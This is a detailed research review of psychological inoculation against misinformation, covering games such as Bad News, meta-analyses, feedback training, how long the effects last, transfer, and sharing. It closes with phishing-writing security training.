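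A third synthesis, the preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, supports the critics. It covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people in a network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once through shared control groups. Inoculation did not improve discrimination but made people more likely to call news false. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without changing bias.

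This preprint provides less evidence about inoculation than you might expect from its total of 30,530, because only 729 people in the main analysis had received inoculation, according to the supplement. Their d′ was 0.002 higher than that of controls (95% interval −0.127 to 0.144). Their criterion was 0.104 stricter (95% interval 0.008 to 0.212), which only just excludes zero. For someone who believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of fake ones, that shift in criterion would lower the figures to about 66% and 26%.

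The three teams studied different sets of interventions. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked only at two games. Simchon and colleagues included videos, whose viewers produce nothing, and the preprint covers media literacy lessons and writing letters to elderly relatives. This variation alone could explain a difference in their average results.

A fourth meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu and colleagues, 2023), compared average ratings instead of using signal detection theory. It combined 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation (d = −0.36) and raised that of real information (d = 0.20). This pattern is hard to explain by suspicion. But Seabrooke and colleagues point out that in the studies Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also analysed, Lu and colleagues found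 mostly lower ratings for real news as well. Other kinds of inoculation may work better than these games.

Control groups matter because scores can change for reasons unrelated to the training. In one experiment with Go Viral!, players' discrimination had improved a week later, but so had that of people who had played Tetris. The headlines in the follow-up test were easier. A synthesis that relies on before-and-after scores will count some of this improvement as a benefit of training.

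The statistical methods also differ. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a separate area for each person, often from only two or three true headlines, and then combined the results of 13 groups. Simchon and colleagues fitted a single hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an average effect and an effect for each experiment, and pulls noisy results towards the average. With so many participants, such a model can detect an improvement too small for any single experiment to establish. However, on scales with a middle point, the preprint treated a middle rating as missing and excluded people with missing values, and it lost about 28% of participants overall. This can exclude a reader who moves from "unsure" to "fairly unreliable", the kind of person a course might affect.

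The conflict over discrimination is partly one of wording. The same modest effect can be described as "no significant improvement" in a small body of data and "consistent improvement" in a large one. The disagreement about suspicion is harder to resolve, because Simchon and colleagues found no added suspicion even for games. The choice of headlines may explain it, since the same game made people suspicious of headline set A but not set B.

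Van der Linden helped to create Bad News and co-wrote the 2025 synthesis. Stafford's main reservation about the synthesis is that it uses only the research group's own experiments. If their fake headlines all have the same clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs and gain little in real life. In that case, 33 experiments with the same flaw would not be 33 times as convincing as one. In the early evaluations, at least, the researchers did write their fake headlines to illustrate the techniques the game teaches. Stafford also cites Hoes and colleagues (2024), who collected independent data and found more scepticism without better discrimination. Still, Simchon and colleagues preregistered their analysis and published their data and code, and Stafford became more inclined to think that inoculation works.

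The critics also have a stake, since Higham and his colleagues promote ROC analysis as the right way to measure these effects and recommend a rival kind of training based on examples and feedback. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but an analysis of everyone's data by an independent team would be more persuasive than another by either side.

Pfänder and Altay are collecting raw data from many laboratories to apply one signal detection analysis to all of it. Their June 2025 presentation, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, included 13 experiments on measures such as warning labels and media literacy lessons, but none on Bad News. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether such measures help people tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical.

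### How large the effect is

The figures of 0.5 and 0.6 from the first evaluations describe how much people lower their ratings of fake headlines, so it would be wrong to quote them as estimates of how much better people become at detecting those headlines.

A fair estimate of the effect of Bad News on its own on discrimination is a d of about 0.1, though both zero and 0.2 are plausible. This is a judgement based on all the evidence. The difference between games and control groups was 0.08, as was the middle value across the experiments in the table. There was no improvement in the preprint or the second Indian study, but Simchon and colleagues reported a consistent one. In these experiments, a d of 0.1 corresponds to a rise of about 0.02 in the area under the curve. If a player were shown 100 pairs of headlines, each with one true and one fake, they would pick out the fake in about two more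 pairs than before.

The effect on suspicion is probably larger in the published tests of Bad News, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, though it varies a lot with the headlines. Even a small increase in suspicion can do more harm than good when most news is true. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 headlines are fake, and a reader becomes stricter by the amount in the preprint, with no change in skill. That reader would reject about two more fake headlines and about 35 more true ones. People already tend to err in this direction. Pfänder and Altay looked at 303 results from 40 countries, and in 203 of them people made more mistakes about true news than false news.

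## Playing the producer compared with reading and with practising detection

Most tests of Bad News compare its players with people who played Tetris or did nothing, which are easy groups to outperform. A trainer choosing a course needs to know whether playing the producer works better than simpler training, such as reading about the same techniques or practising on examples. McGuire's students resisted attacks better after reading refutations than after writing them, but they never produced any attacks, so the modern games allow a closer comparison.

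### Games against graphics

In *Game-based inoculation versus graphic-based inoculation to combat misinformation*, Hu, Ju and colleagues (2023) built a five-minute game for the Chinese platform WeChat, in which players spread misinformation to gain followers. The game covers eight techniques, including fake experts, false evidence and automated accounts that make an opinion look popular. The researchers randomly assigned 180 people, mostly university students, to three groups of 60. One group played the game, one studied graphics about the same techniques, and one played Tetris. All three groups rated the accuracy of five true and five false social media posts on a scale from 1 to 5 before the training, right after it and two weeks later.

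Right after the training, the game group rated the false posts 0.59 points lower than the Tetris group did, a significant difference. The graphics group rated them 0.30 points lower than the Tetris group, which was not significant. Hu and colleagues concluded that the game worked better than the graphics, and that active inoculation therefore works better than passive. This doesn't follow, because a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. When compared directly, the game group rated the posts 0.30 points lower than the graphics group (d = −0.45, 95% interval −1.04 to 0.14, p = .248), so the game may be far better than the graphics or slightly worse.

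Two weeks later, both groups still rated the false posts significantly lower than the Tetris group did, by 0.61 points for the game and 0.40 for the graphics. The gap between the game and graphics groups had shrunk to about 0.2, and they hardly differed in how willing they were to share false posts. Neither kind of training significantly changed ratings of true posts, which suggests that it didn't make people more suspicious of posts in general, though Hu and colleagues didn't calculate how well participants told true posts from false ones.

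Even if the game had clearly worked better than the graphics, that would not have shown that producing attacks was the reason. The players chose what to post from a menu and watched their audience react, so they also got a story and a kind of feedback. Hu and colleagues describe a warning before the game and corrections after it, but mention neither for the graphics. They attribute the game's supposed advantage to the way games engage several senses at once, which has nothing to do with producing attacks.

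*Towards Psychological Herd Immunity* (Basol and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison between the game Go Viral! and existing UNESCO infographics about COVID-19 misinformation. Both helped people spot misinformation, and the game's effects were somewhat larger. The two groups studied different material, so the game's advantage may have come from better content.

### What "active" means in the meta-analysis

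Pooling many studies can make up for small samples. In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, Lu and colleagues pooled studies to compare active with passive inoculation. They define active inoculation as people generating their own rebuttals, but they counted videos and games as active, and graphics and courses as passive, because videos and games seemed more likely to prompt a response. People who watch a video produce nothing, so this comparison can't show what producing rebuttals adds.

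Active interventions did not outperform passive ones. Active interventions lowered the credibility of misinformation by d = 0.27 and passive ones by d = 0.43, but the difference was not significant. Passive interventions also raised the credibility of real information (d = 0.38), while active ones left it about the same (d = −0.03), and this difference was significant.

That may be because of what the passive interventions taught. Lu and colleagues also divided the studies by whether they answered particular claims or taught general techniques, and answering claims improved responses to real information more. They suggest that interventions that answer claims focus more on the reliable statements. Someone who has just read that scientists agree about climate change will probably find that statement more credible afterwards, but be no better at judging other statements. The two divisions overlap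 heavily, and they give identical results for willingness to share real information (0.25 and 0.06), apparently because the passive studies were the ones that answered claims and the active studies were the ones that taught techniques. Lu and colleagues don't compare active and passive interventions on credibility discernment, the difference between ratings of real and false information, which improved by 0.20 across 12 studies.

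Publication bias is another problem. A standard test suggested that studies with disappointing results on the credibility of misinformation were missing from the literature. When Lu and colleagues added estimates of the missing studies, the overall effect shrank from −0.36 to −0.14. The same procedure reduced the effect on real information from 0.20 to 0.04, although the test had found no significant bias there. The estimate for discernment needed no adjustment.

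In an August 2025 letter to the journal, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised "some serious concerns" about the meta-analysis. They noted that other researchers had cited it widely and that it had been used in a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association. Two weeks before the letter appeared, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, had changed the stated inclusion criteria from randomised trials only to also allow quasi-experimental studies, in which researchers compare groups without assigning people to them at random. They reported that removing one such study, by Apuke and colleagues, gave comparable results. At least one other study in the analysis, a trial of videos about vaccines, is described as quasi-experimental in its title.

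### Practice at sorting headlines

The most direct way to train people to detect fake news is to have them practise detecting it. *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) compared Bad News with this kind of practice, in the form of inductive learning, which means learning a category from examples without being told the rules. Inductive learning has helped people tell apart species of birds and butterflies, and paintings by different artists.

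The researchers randomly assigned 282 Americans to four groups. One group sorted 42 headlines, half true and half fake, and found out after each answer whether it was right. A second did the same exercise with brighter colours, badges, a progress bar and a chatty narrator. A third played Bad News, and the fourth had no training. As a warning, all four groups read the same short statement about why telling true from false matters. They then rated 36 new headlines, half true and half fake.

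The average area under the ROC curve was 0.79 for the untrained group, plain sorting and Bad News, and 0.81 for sorting with badges. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were about 38 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did, under a standard assumption about how large the differences might be. But with about 70 people per group, the margin of error on any single comparison is about a third of a standard deviation. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from either kind of training, but it can't rule out a benefit of d = 0.1 or 0.2.

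Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suspect that Bad News failed because it shows players only fakes, so they have nothing to compare them with. In a separate analysis of individual headlines, people who sorted headlines rated 15 of the 18 fake ones lower than the untrained group did, while Bad News players rated only 8 lower. This fits the explanation, but the differences between the trained groups were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

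The team then redesigned the exercise in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026). Trainees first looked at 32 headlines labelled true or false, in groups of eight that were all true or all false, to help them notice what each kind had in common. They then sorted 32 more in mixed order, with feedback, to help them notice how the two kinds differed. During the training, they also predicted how well they would do later and wrote down any patterns they saw.

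| Experiment | People | Control group | Area under the curve, trained | Area under the curve, control | Gain in discrimination (d) | Shift towards calling news false (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | No activity | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 483 | Pac-Man for 15 minutes | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| 3 | 438 | No activity | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The first experiment ordered the headlines from easy to hard. Its evidence was weak, and the researchers tested the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random. The second experiment added badges that depended on the trainee's score and an explanation of why fake news matters. The gain in discrimination shrank and was no longer significant, although a separate analysis still found a wider gap between the ratings of true and false headlines. A month later, no benefit remained, either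 for judging headlines or for telling real websites from fake ones.

The researchers thought the badges might have discouraged people by showing them that their scores were falling as the headlines got harder. To check this, they removed the 76 of the 241 trainees whose scores had fallen most, and the gain rose to 0.28. This is weak support, because removing the people who did worst in training will usually improve a group's average, and they removed nobody comparable from the control group. In the third experiment they ordered the sorting exercise from hard to easy, and the gain was significant again, this time with strong evidence. They don't claim that the new order was responsible, since the experiments also differed in other ways.

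Across all three experiments combined, discrimination improved by 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.35. This means picking out the fake in about four more of every 100 pairs of headlines. The gain is larger than the estimate of about 0.1 for Bad News, and the intervention took about as long as the game. However, no experiment has compared either redesigned version directly with the game, so the difference could come from the headlines or the participants.

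Sorting also made people more suspicious, by a combined 0.43. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues argue that this is mostly a by-product of better detection, because the measure of bias also rises when people correctly lower their ratings of false news and don't change their ratings of true news. That fits the first two experiments, where ratings of true headlines did not change significantly. In the third, ratings of true headlines fell significantly, so some of the shift was probably general suspicion.

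To help separate the effect of exposure from that of feedback, the researchers ran the exercise again without the labels and without telling people whether their answers were right. After seeing 62 headlines and thinking hard about them, people were no better at telling true news from false, and they trusted both less. This suggests that exposure to attacks without answers can make people more suspicious without making them better at detection. The comparison with the main experiments is tentative because this test had only one group, which the researchers measured before and after.

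How much practice can help also depends on how visibly the fakes differ from the real thing. When Seabrooke and colleagues used a similar exercise to teach people to tell photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones, the gain reached a d of 1.82. Generated faces share visible features, such as unusually regular proportions. A false headline about microchips in vaccines may look just like a true one, so readers need some knowledge of vaccines to reject it. Producing attacks has the same limitation, because inventing false headlines doesn't teach a person which of somebody else's headlines are true.

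### Adding feedback to the games

The game's designers have also tested adding feedback to the game. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments. In the first, 191 people played Bad News and then rated 12 posts. A randomly chosen half also had to name the manipulation technique in each post and were told whether their answers were right. A week later, everyone rated a different set of posts, which they had last seen before the game. Players who had received feedback lowered their ratings of misinformation by 0.56 standard deviations more than the other players did, and raised their ratings of real news by 1.03 standard deviations more.

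The second experiment, with 312 people in Britain, compared three kinds of feedback after the game with no feedback. Telling players only whether each answer was right lowered their ratings of misinformation by an extra 0.35 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real news by an extra 0.47. Players who also had to name the technique did no better, even though the game is built around techniques. Their ratings of real news rose by an extra 0.41, but their extra drop of 0.21 for misinformation was not clearly different from zero. Leder and colleagues suggest that guessing the technique may have distracted people from judging reliability.

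The largest gains, 0.71 for misinformation and 0.74 for real news, came from telling players that the correct rating was always the lowest or highest on the scale. Part of these gains is an artefact, because people can widen the gap between their ratings just by using the ends of the scale. Leder and colleagues consider this version impractical outside the laboratory.

In the other four experiments, which took place inside the games, volunteers rated the same items before and after playing. One used Harmony Square, in which the player runs an influence campaign to stir up trouble in a peaceful community. The feedback exercise came at the end and had four or five headlines, with a short explanation after each answer. The table shows the average change in ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

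| Game | People | Feedback | False items | True items | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square | 257 | No | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Harmony Square | 302 | Yes | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News | 960 | No | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Bad News | 930 | Yes | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |
| Bad News, with a standardised headline test | 419 | Yes | −0.18 | +0.19 | +0.37 |
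| Bad News, with the items from the Harmony Square test | 882 | Yes | −0.16 | +0.36 | +0.51 |

Without feedback, players trusted true and false items less by similar amounts, whereas with feedback they trusted true items more than before. The improvement came entirely from the true items, because ratings of false ones fell less with feedback than without it. The exercise directly encourages trust in true items. When a player calls a real headline misleading, the game shows a message that warns against being too sceptical and includes the line "sometimes a headline is just a headline".

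The gains look smaller when measured by the area under the ROC curve, at 0.39 for Harmony Square and 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19 for the three tests of Bad News. One of the two smallest gains was not significant. So feedback removed the unwanted suspicion more reliably than it improved discrimination. These four experiments also lacked random assignment. The researchers switched the exercise on and off at different times, so people who played in different months may have differed in other ways.

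All the participants in the six experiments played a game, so the experiments do not show whether feedback works without one. Leder and colleagues acknowledge that it might, and the sorting experiments of 2026 suggest that it does, at least briefly.

They answer that a course should not be judged by ratings of headlines alone, because whether people take it voluntarily is also part of whether it works. In their view, few people would volunteer to rate a handful of headlines and read the corrections, and such an exercise would be of little use in schools. Games have a story, rewards and sometimes humour, and people play them by choice.

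This is a reasonable argument about reach, because an exercise can only help people who start it, and Bad News has many players. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues concede that people would have to choose to spend 15 minutes on their sorting exercise, and that those who did would probably be unrepresentative. The evidence on enjoyment is less favourable to the game. In the 2023 experiment, 69% of those who had done the plain sorting exercise said they would be willing to repeat it in their own time, compared with 56% of Bad News players and 43% of those who had sorted headlines for badges. These answers came from paid participants, who may not be typical of people who look for a game online.

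If the game helps mainly by getting people to do a feedback exercise, another entertaining format might attract them just as well as playing the producer does. An employer who can require staff to attend has less need of the game.

### The comparison nobody has made

Together, these experiments cover no training, a game alone, feedback alone, and a game with feedback, but no single experiment includes all four. The 2023 experiment had no group that received both the game and feedback, and Leder and colleagues had no group that received feedback alone. An experiment that tested all four groups on the same headlines would show whether a game adds anything once people are getting feedback.

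It still wouldn't isolate production, because a game also supplies examples, explanations, a story and a score. Isolating production would take a matched-exposure control, which would be easy to arrange with Bad News. Researchers could record each player's game and show it to a partner at the same speed, including the posts the player chose and the resulting badges and followers. Even then, the result would apply to picking fake stories from a menu, and inventing them might have a different effect.

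Such an experiment would have to be large. If Bad News as a whole improves discrimination by a d of about 0.1, the part due to production is probably no larger. An experiment with two separate groups would need almost 1,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. Hu and colleagues had 60 per group, and the 2023 comparison of Bad News with sorting had about 70.

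## How long the protection lasts and which attacks it covers

Most of the tests described so far took place within minutes of the training. Outside the laboratory, the next attack may come weeks later and use a trick the training didn't cover. A small gain in skill could justify 15 minutes of training if it lasted for years and applied to most attacks.

### Bad News players two and three months later

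In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, which reports three experiments. People played either Bad News or Tetris and rated headlines before and after. In the first experiment, 118 people completed three further tests, the last of them about 13 weeks after the game. In the second, 110 people took one test right after the game and then none for two months. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, give the average reliability ratings:

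| Experiment and headlines | Group | Before | Right after | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tests for 13 weeks, fake | Bad News | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.49 |
| Regular tests for 13 weeks, fake | Tetris | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Regular tests for 13 weeks, real | Bad News | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.18 |
| Regular tests for 13 weeks, real | Tetris | 5.85 | 5.87 | 5.47 |
| No tests for two months, fake | Bad News | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
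| No tests for two months, fake | Tetris | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.32 |
| No tests for two months, real | Bad News | 4.62 | 4.23 | 4.60 |
| No tests for two months, real | Tetris | 4.69 | 4.57 | 4.52 |

Players who were tested regularly trusted the fake headlines slightly less after three months than they had right after the game. Most of the effect wore off in players who were not tested regularly. Right after the game, their ratings of fake headlines had fallen by 0.43 points more than the Tetris group's, but two months later the difference was 0.15 points, which was not significant.

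The players' distrust of real headlines also wore off, so this unwanted effect may fade along with the benefit. However, the experiment used only three real headlines, and Maertens and colleagues consider the average across them unreliable.

The tests probably helped keep the effect going by giving the Bad News players practice. To rate a headline, they had to recall the techniques from the game and look for them, and recalling something strengthens the memory of it. The tests were not enough on their own, because the Tetris players, who had no lesson to recall, took them too, and their ratings of fake headlines fell by only 0.27 in three months. In the third experiment, the researchers also ruled out that the Bad News players had simply memorised their earlier answers.

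Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, had some people in a study of 503 watch an inoculation video and judge social media posts straight afterwards. Two days later, these people were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42). People who watched the video without the immediate test were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). A second study, of 673 people, gave very similar results with a game instead of a video, and indicated that the immediate test helps by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

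The players in the 2021 experiment had also practised detection three times before their final test, so it would be misleading to say that 15 minutes of playing the producer alone protects people for three months. Even the players who went two months without a test had taken one right after the game. Someone who plays but takes no test afterwards may forget sooner than they did.

### Text, game and video

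In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed up with five preregistered experiments on 11,759 Americans, comparing three training formats. In the text and game experiments, each trained person took only one test after the training, either immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later, so earlier tests could not refresh anyone's memory. Some people also received a booster, a second dose of training, at around 10 days.

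The text experiment had 1,825 participants. The trained groups read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change and about attempts to cast doubt on it. All participants saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and immediately afterward estimated what percentage of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. The correct answer is 97%. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among people who hadn't read the message. Among those who had just read it, the estimate rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition.

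In the game experiment, 674 people either played Bad News or were in a control group, and the researchers analysed their ratings of misleading posts. The other three experiments used a video about emotionally manipulative language. In the last of these, 2,220 people judged how manipulative ten posts were. The researchers wrote a manipulative and a neutral version of each news story and showed each person one of the two at random. Unlike the game test, this test measures how well people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, but manipulative language can also appear in true stories.

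The table gives the advantage over untrained people, in standard deviations.

| Format | Right after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video, with a test right after it | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The video's effect appears to have lasted best, but everyone in that experiment took a test right after watching it, and Maertens and colleagues count a test as a kind of booster. In an earlier experiment with 2,219 people, where separate groups took the immediate and later tests, the video's effect was no longer significant after two weeks.

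The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and lost much less over the next three weeks. The researchers compare this to a forgetting curve, which is steepest at the start. This pattern contradicts an older idea, close to McGuire's, that protection can grow for some days as people think of more arguments.

Bad News, the only format in which people produced attacks, kept about 31% of its initial effect after nine days, compared with 52% for the text after eight. This doesn't show that producing attacks makes people forget faster. Readers of the text learned one fact and were tested on it, whereas players of the game learned six techniques and had to apply them to unfamiliar posts. Dropouts also left the game experiment with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The 95% interval for its nine-day estimate runs from −0.01 to 0.50, which includes the text's 0.38.

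The few comparisons between formats that teach the same kind of thing are more informative, but they disagree. Maertens and colleagues report that, in a 2021 study by Basol and colleagues, protection from text about techniques faded faster than protection from a game about techniques. In the Chinese experiment by Hu and colleagues, the game's lead over the graphics shrank within two weeks. So far, the evidence doesn't establish that active inoculation lasts longer, though psychologists have expected it to because it takes more mental effort.

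One of the paper's reviewers also objected to calling 30 days "long-term" and to comparing such brief protection with a vaccine. In the published peer review file, the researchers replied that memory research uses "long-term" for anything beyond a few seconds. They kept the word in the title but added a warning that psychological inoculation protects less than a real vaccine and wears off sooner.

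### Memory and motivation

Maertens and colleagues considered three explanations of why the protection fades. The first, which is closest to McGuire's theory, is that the warning motivates people to defend themselves, but this motivation gradually fades. The second is that people forget what they learned. The third is that motivation helps people learn the material, but how long the protection lasts depends mainly on how well they remember it.

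The researchers compared these explanations by quizzing people on the training and asking how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. In all three formats, people who remembered more of the training were better at resisting or detecting misinformation. Motivation was less strongly related to performance, and for Bad News it had no significant direct relationship with it.

The boosters also improved memory but had no noticeable effect on motivation. Reading the text a second time raised quiz scores at 29 days by 0.74 standard deviations compared with reading it once. The booster for Bad News was a new five-minute chapter in which players chose three techniques to revise and used them again. It raised quiz scores by 0.54 standard deviations.

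In the last video experiment, the researchers tried to separate the two influences by comparing three boosters. The first used emotional music and warned people about manipulation without explaining how it works. The second explained the technique again without the music or the warning. The third repeated the original video. At 29 days, the advantage over untrained people was 0.44 after the explanation, 0.26 after the warning, 0.25 after the repeated video and 0.23 with no booster.

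The warning didn't make people more motivated (d = 0.02), so the experiment can't show what extra motivation would have done, and its support for memory is weaker than it looks. John Banas, one of the reviewers, doubted that this booster would work, since motivated people still need something to think about.

Memory doesn't explain other results from the same experiments well. Watching the video again raised quiz scores slightly more than the new explanation did (0.33 compared with 0.27), yet it barely improved detection. Bad News players who had the booster remembered more at 29 days than those who hadn't, but the game still had no significant effect on their ratings. Remembering the content of a course may not be enough to use it. The quiz may also test the wrong memories, because some questions are about details such as which example the video gave. Attentive people probably also remember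 more and judge posts more carefully, which would make memory and detection correlate even if neither affected the other.

Memory is still a better explanation than motivation, mainly because of the effect of testing Capewell and colleagues found. But a trainer can't assume that whatever raises quiz scores will also improve detection. The results favour refresher sessions that give a short new explanation or a test over ones that repeat the whole course.

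### Attacks the training did not cover

If people rely on their memory of specific techniques, training should protect them against familiar techniques applied to new subjects, but much less against new techniques.

There is good evidence that training on one subject can protect people on another. In *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021) showed some of their 591 British participants a five-minute training video about hasty generalisations, emotional appeals and polarisation, and showed others a video about bitcoin. The training video used generic political examples and never mentioned Islam. Everyone then watched either an Islamophobic or a radical-Islamist video that used the same three techniques. People who had seen the training video found both kinds less reliable and agreed with them less than the bitcoin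 group did. Nobody watched an honest video about Islam, though, so the training may have made people doubt any video on the subject.

*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) is the usual source on techniques that the training did not cover. It reports that Bad News had an effect of d = 0.37 on misinformation that used the game's techniques and 0.10 on misinformation that did not. The two figures come from separate experiments with different people, headlines and questions. Both experiments surveyed volunteers inside the game and had no control group.

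In the first experiment, 1,216 players rated the reliability of the same nine posts before and after the game. Six were real examples of the techniques in the game, such as a headline about a "horrific" television show inspiring suicide. One was a false claim about the coronavirus, and two were true. The average rating of the misleading posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the second, 968 players rated the accuracy of four true and four false headlines before the game and eight different ones afterwards. Some saw the two sets in the opposite order. The false headlines did not explicitly use any of the game's techniques. Their average accuracy rating fell from 2.52 to 2.41, but the change depended on the order of the sets, falling by 0.26 in one group and rising by 0.05 in the other.

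A fall of 0.11 points is equivalent to one player in nine lowering every rating by one point while nobody else changes theirs. Roozenbeek and colleagues calculated the d of 0.10 from how much each player changed. If the changes follow a bell curve, this d means that about 54 players in 100 trusted the false headlines less after the game, while 46 trusted them more. The paper's own interpretation isn't quite right, because it compares the two sets of ratings instead, with 54% of the later ratings below the earlier average and 50% expected if the game had no effect.

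In the first experiment, players lowered their ratings of true posts as well as misleading ones, while in the second, their ratings of true headlines stayed the same on average. The gap between ratings of true and misleading items therefore grew by nearly the same amount in both, with a d of 0.10 for the taught techniques and 0.08 for the other headlines. So the game made players more distrustful of posts that used its techniques, but apparently didn't improve their ability to tell those posts from true ones any more than it did with the other headlines.

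The memory explanation predicts the difference between 0.37 and 0.10, but not the near tie between 0.10 and 0.08. The near tie could be a coincidence, since the first experiment had only two true posts. But Leder and colleagues found that naming the technique added nothing to simple feedback, which also counts against the idea that detection depends on remembering techniques.

Some protection also extends further than memory of a technique can easily explain. Lewandowsky and Yesilada describe a study by Parker and colleagues in which inoculating students against unprotected sex also gave them some protection against binge drinking. McGuire's refutations also protected against new arguments after a week. General wariness could explain both results.

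Researchers could test whether detection itself improves only for the techniques people have been taught. They would teach each person three of the six techniques, chosen at random, and test everyone on true headlines and on fake ones that together cover all six. Each technique would be familiar to half the participants and new to the rest, so differences between the headlines would cancel out. Roozenbeek and colleagues call for a more controlled test of this kind.

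### From rating posts to sharing them

People who recognise a story as false may still share it when they expect social rewards or find it entertaining, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. People can also fail to use a skill outside the laboratory because no test question prompts them to look for manipulation.

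The same is true of some tests outside the laboratory. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), researchers designed five short videos with Google's Jigsaw unit and ran two as YouTube ads. Viewers became better at identifying the techniques in headlines, but only when they were asked to.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) removed this prompt in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Across four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and liked or shared posts as they normally would. Partway through, they watched either the video about emotional language or an unrelated one about bananas, freezer burn or curling.

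Two of the experiments used a feed of real tweets, and the inoculation video had no effect on how often people shared emotional ones. This is limited evidence against the video, because an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative, and a well-trained person might be right to share it. The other two experiments used posts that researchers had written to be clearly manipulative or neutral. When emotional language was the only manipulative technique in the feed, the video made people share fewer of the manipulative posts (d = 0.16). When the feed also included personal attacks, scapegoating and other techniques, the video did not reduce sharing of the emotional posts.

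That last result suggests that people can forget to apply a lesson within minutes, even to the technique they have just learned about. Wang and colleagues point out that a feed with only one kind of manipulation resembles the usual test after training, and may itself reinforce the lesson. They didn't ask participants to identify manipulation, so the experiments don't show whether people failed to notice it or noticed it and shared the posts anyway.

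The largest field study of real sharing is inconclusive. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two advertising campaigns on Twitter that targeted 967,640 users in total. Half were meant to see a 30-second version of the video about emotional language, and half a control video. The researchers expected the first group to post negative, emotional content and links to unreliable sites less often, but they found no meaningful change in either. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites in both groups.

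However, the platform showed advertisements to only some of the people on the lists. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that about 7.5% could have seen a video, but they could not tell which ones. If the inoculation video had led all of them to post 20% fewer unreliable links, the total for their group would have fallen by only 1.5%. The researchers also compared periods of different lengths around the start of the second campaign and found significant effects in opposite directions, which they regard as noise.

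Both studies of sharing had people watch a video, which fits into a feed more easily than a 15-minute game. They therefore provide no direct evidence about whether people who have produced fake news later share less of it.

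## Writing phishing emails as security training

Players of Bad News mostly pick their fake stories from a menu. Some security trainers instead have office staff write whole phishing emails, which imitate a trustworthy sender to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give away a password. This is closer to a direct test of whether generating attacks improves detection than the games are, because the trainees write the same kind of attack they later have to spot.

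Trainers also have a practical reason to try something new, because conventional courses often tell people to look for language errors and bad layouts, which AI-written emails need not have. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes a field experiment with 7,700 participants in which AI-generated phishing emails were three times as effective as generic ones. AI has also removed most of the cost of personalised phishing, or spear phishing, which used to be expensive to produce. Someone who understands how attackers plan an email might notice an odd request even when the language and layout have no errors.

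### Watching a cybercriminal, then writing

Sarah Ying Zheng and Ingolf Becker tested this idea in *Phishing to Improve Detection* (2023), which reports two experiments with 183 people in total. In the adversarial training, participants watched a fictitious cybercriminal explain how to devise a targeted phishing email, then wrote their own. Other participants had conventional training or none. People who completed the conventional training were nearly three times as likely to fall for a simulated attack as those who completed the adversarial training. Chen, Sacré and colleagues cite this result in *The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Training on Self-efficacy* (2024), and add that the conventional training was a video and that the experiment took place within an organisation.

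This effect is much larger than any shown for the game Bad News. If 30% of people fell for the attack after conventional training and 10% after adversarial training, the difference on the bell-curve model would be about 0.76 standard deviations, compared with an estimated improvement in discrimination of 0.1 for Bad News.

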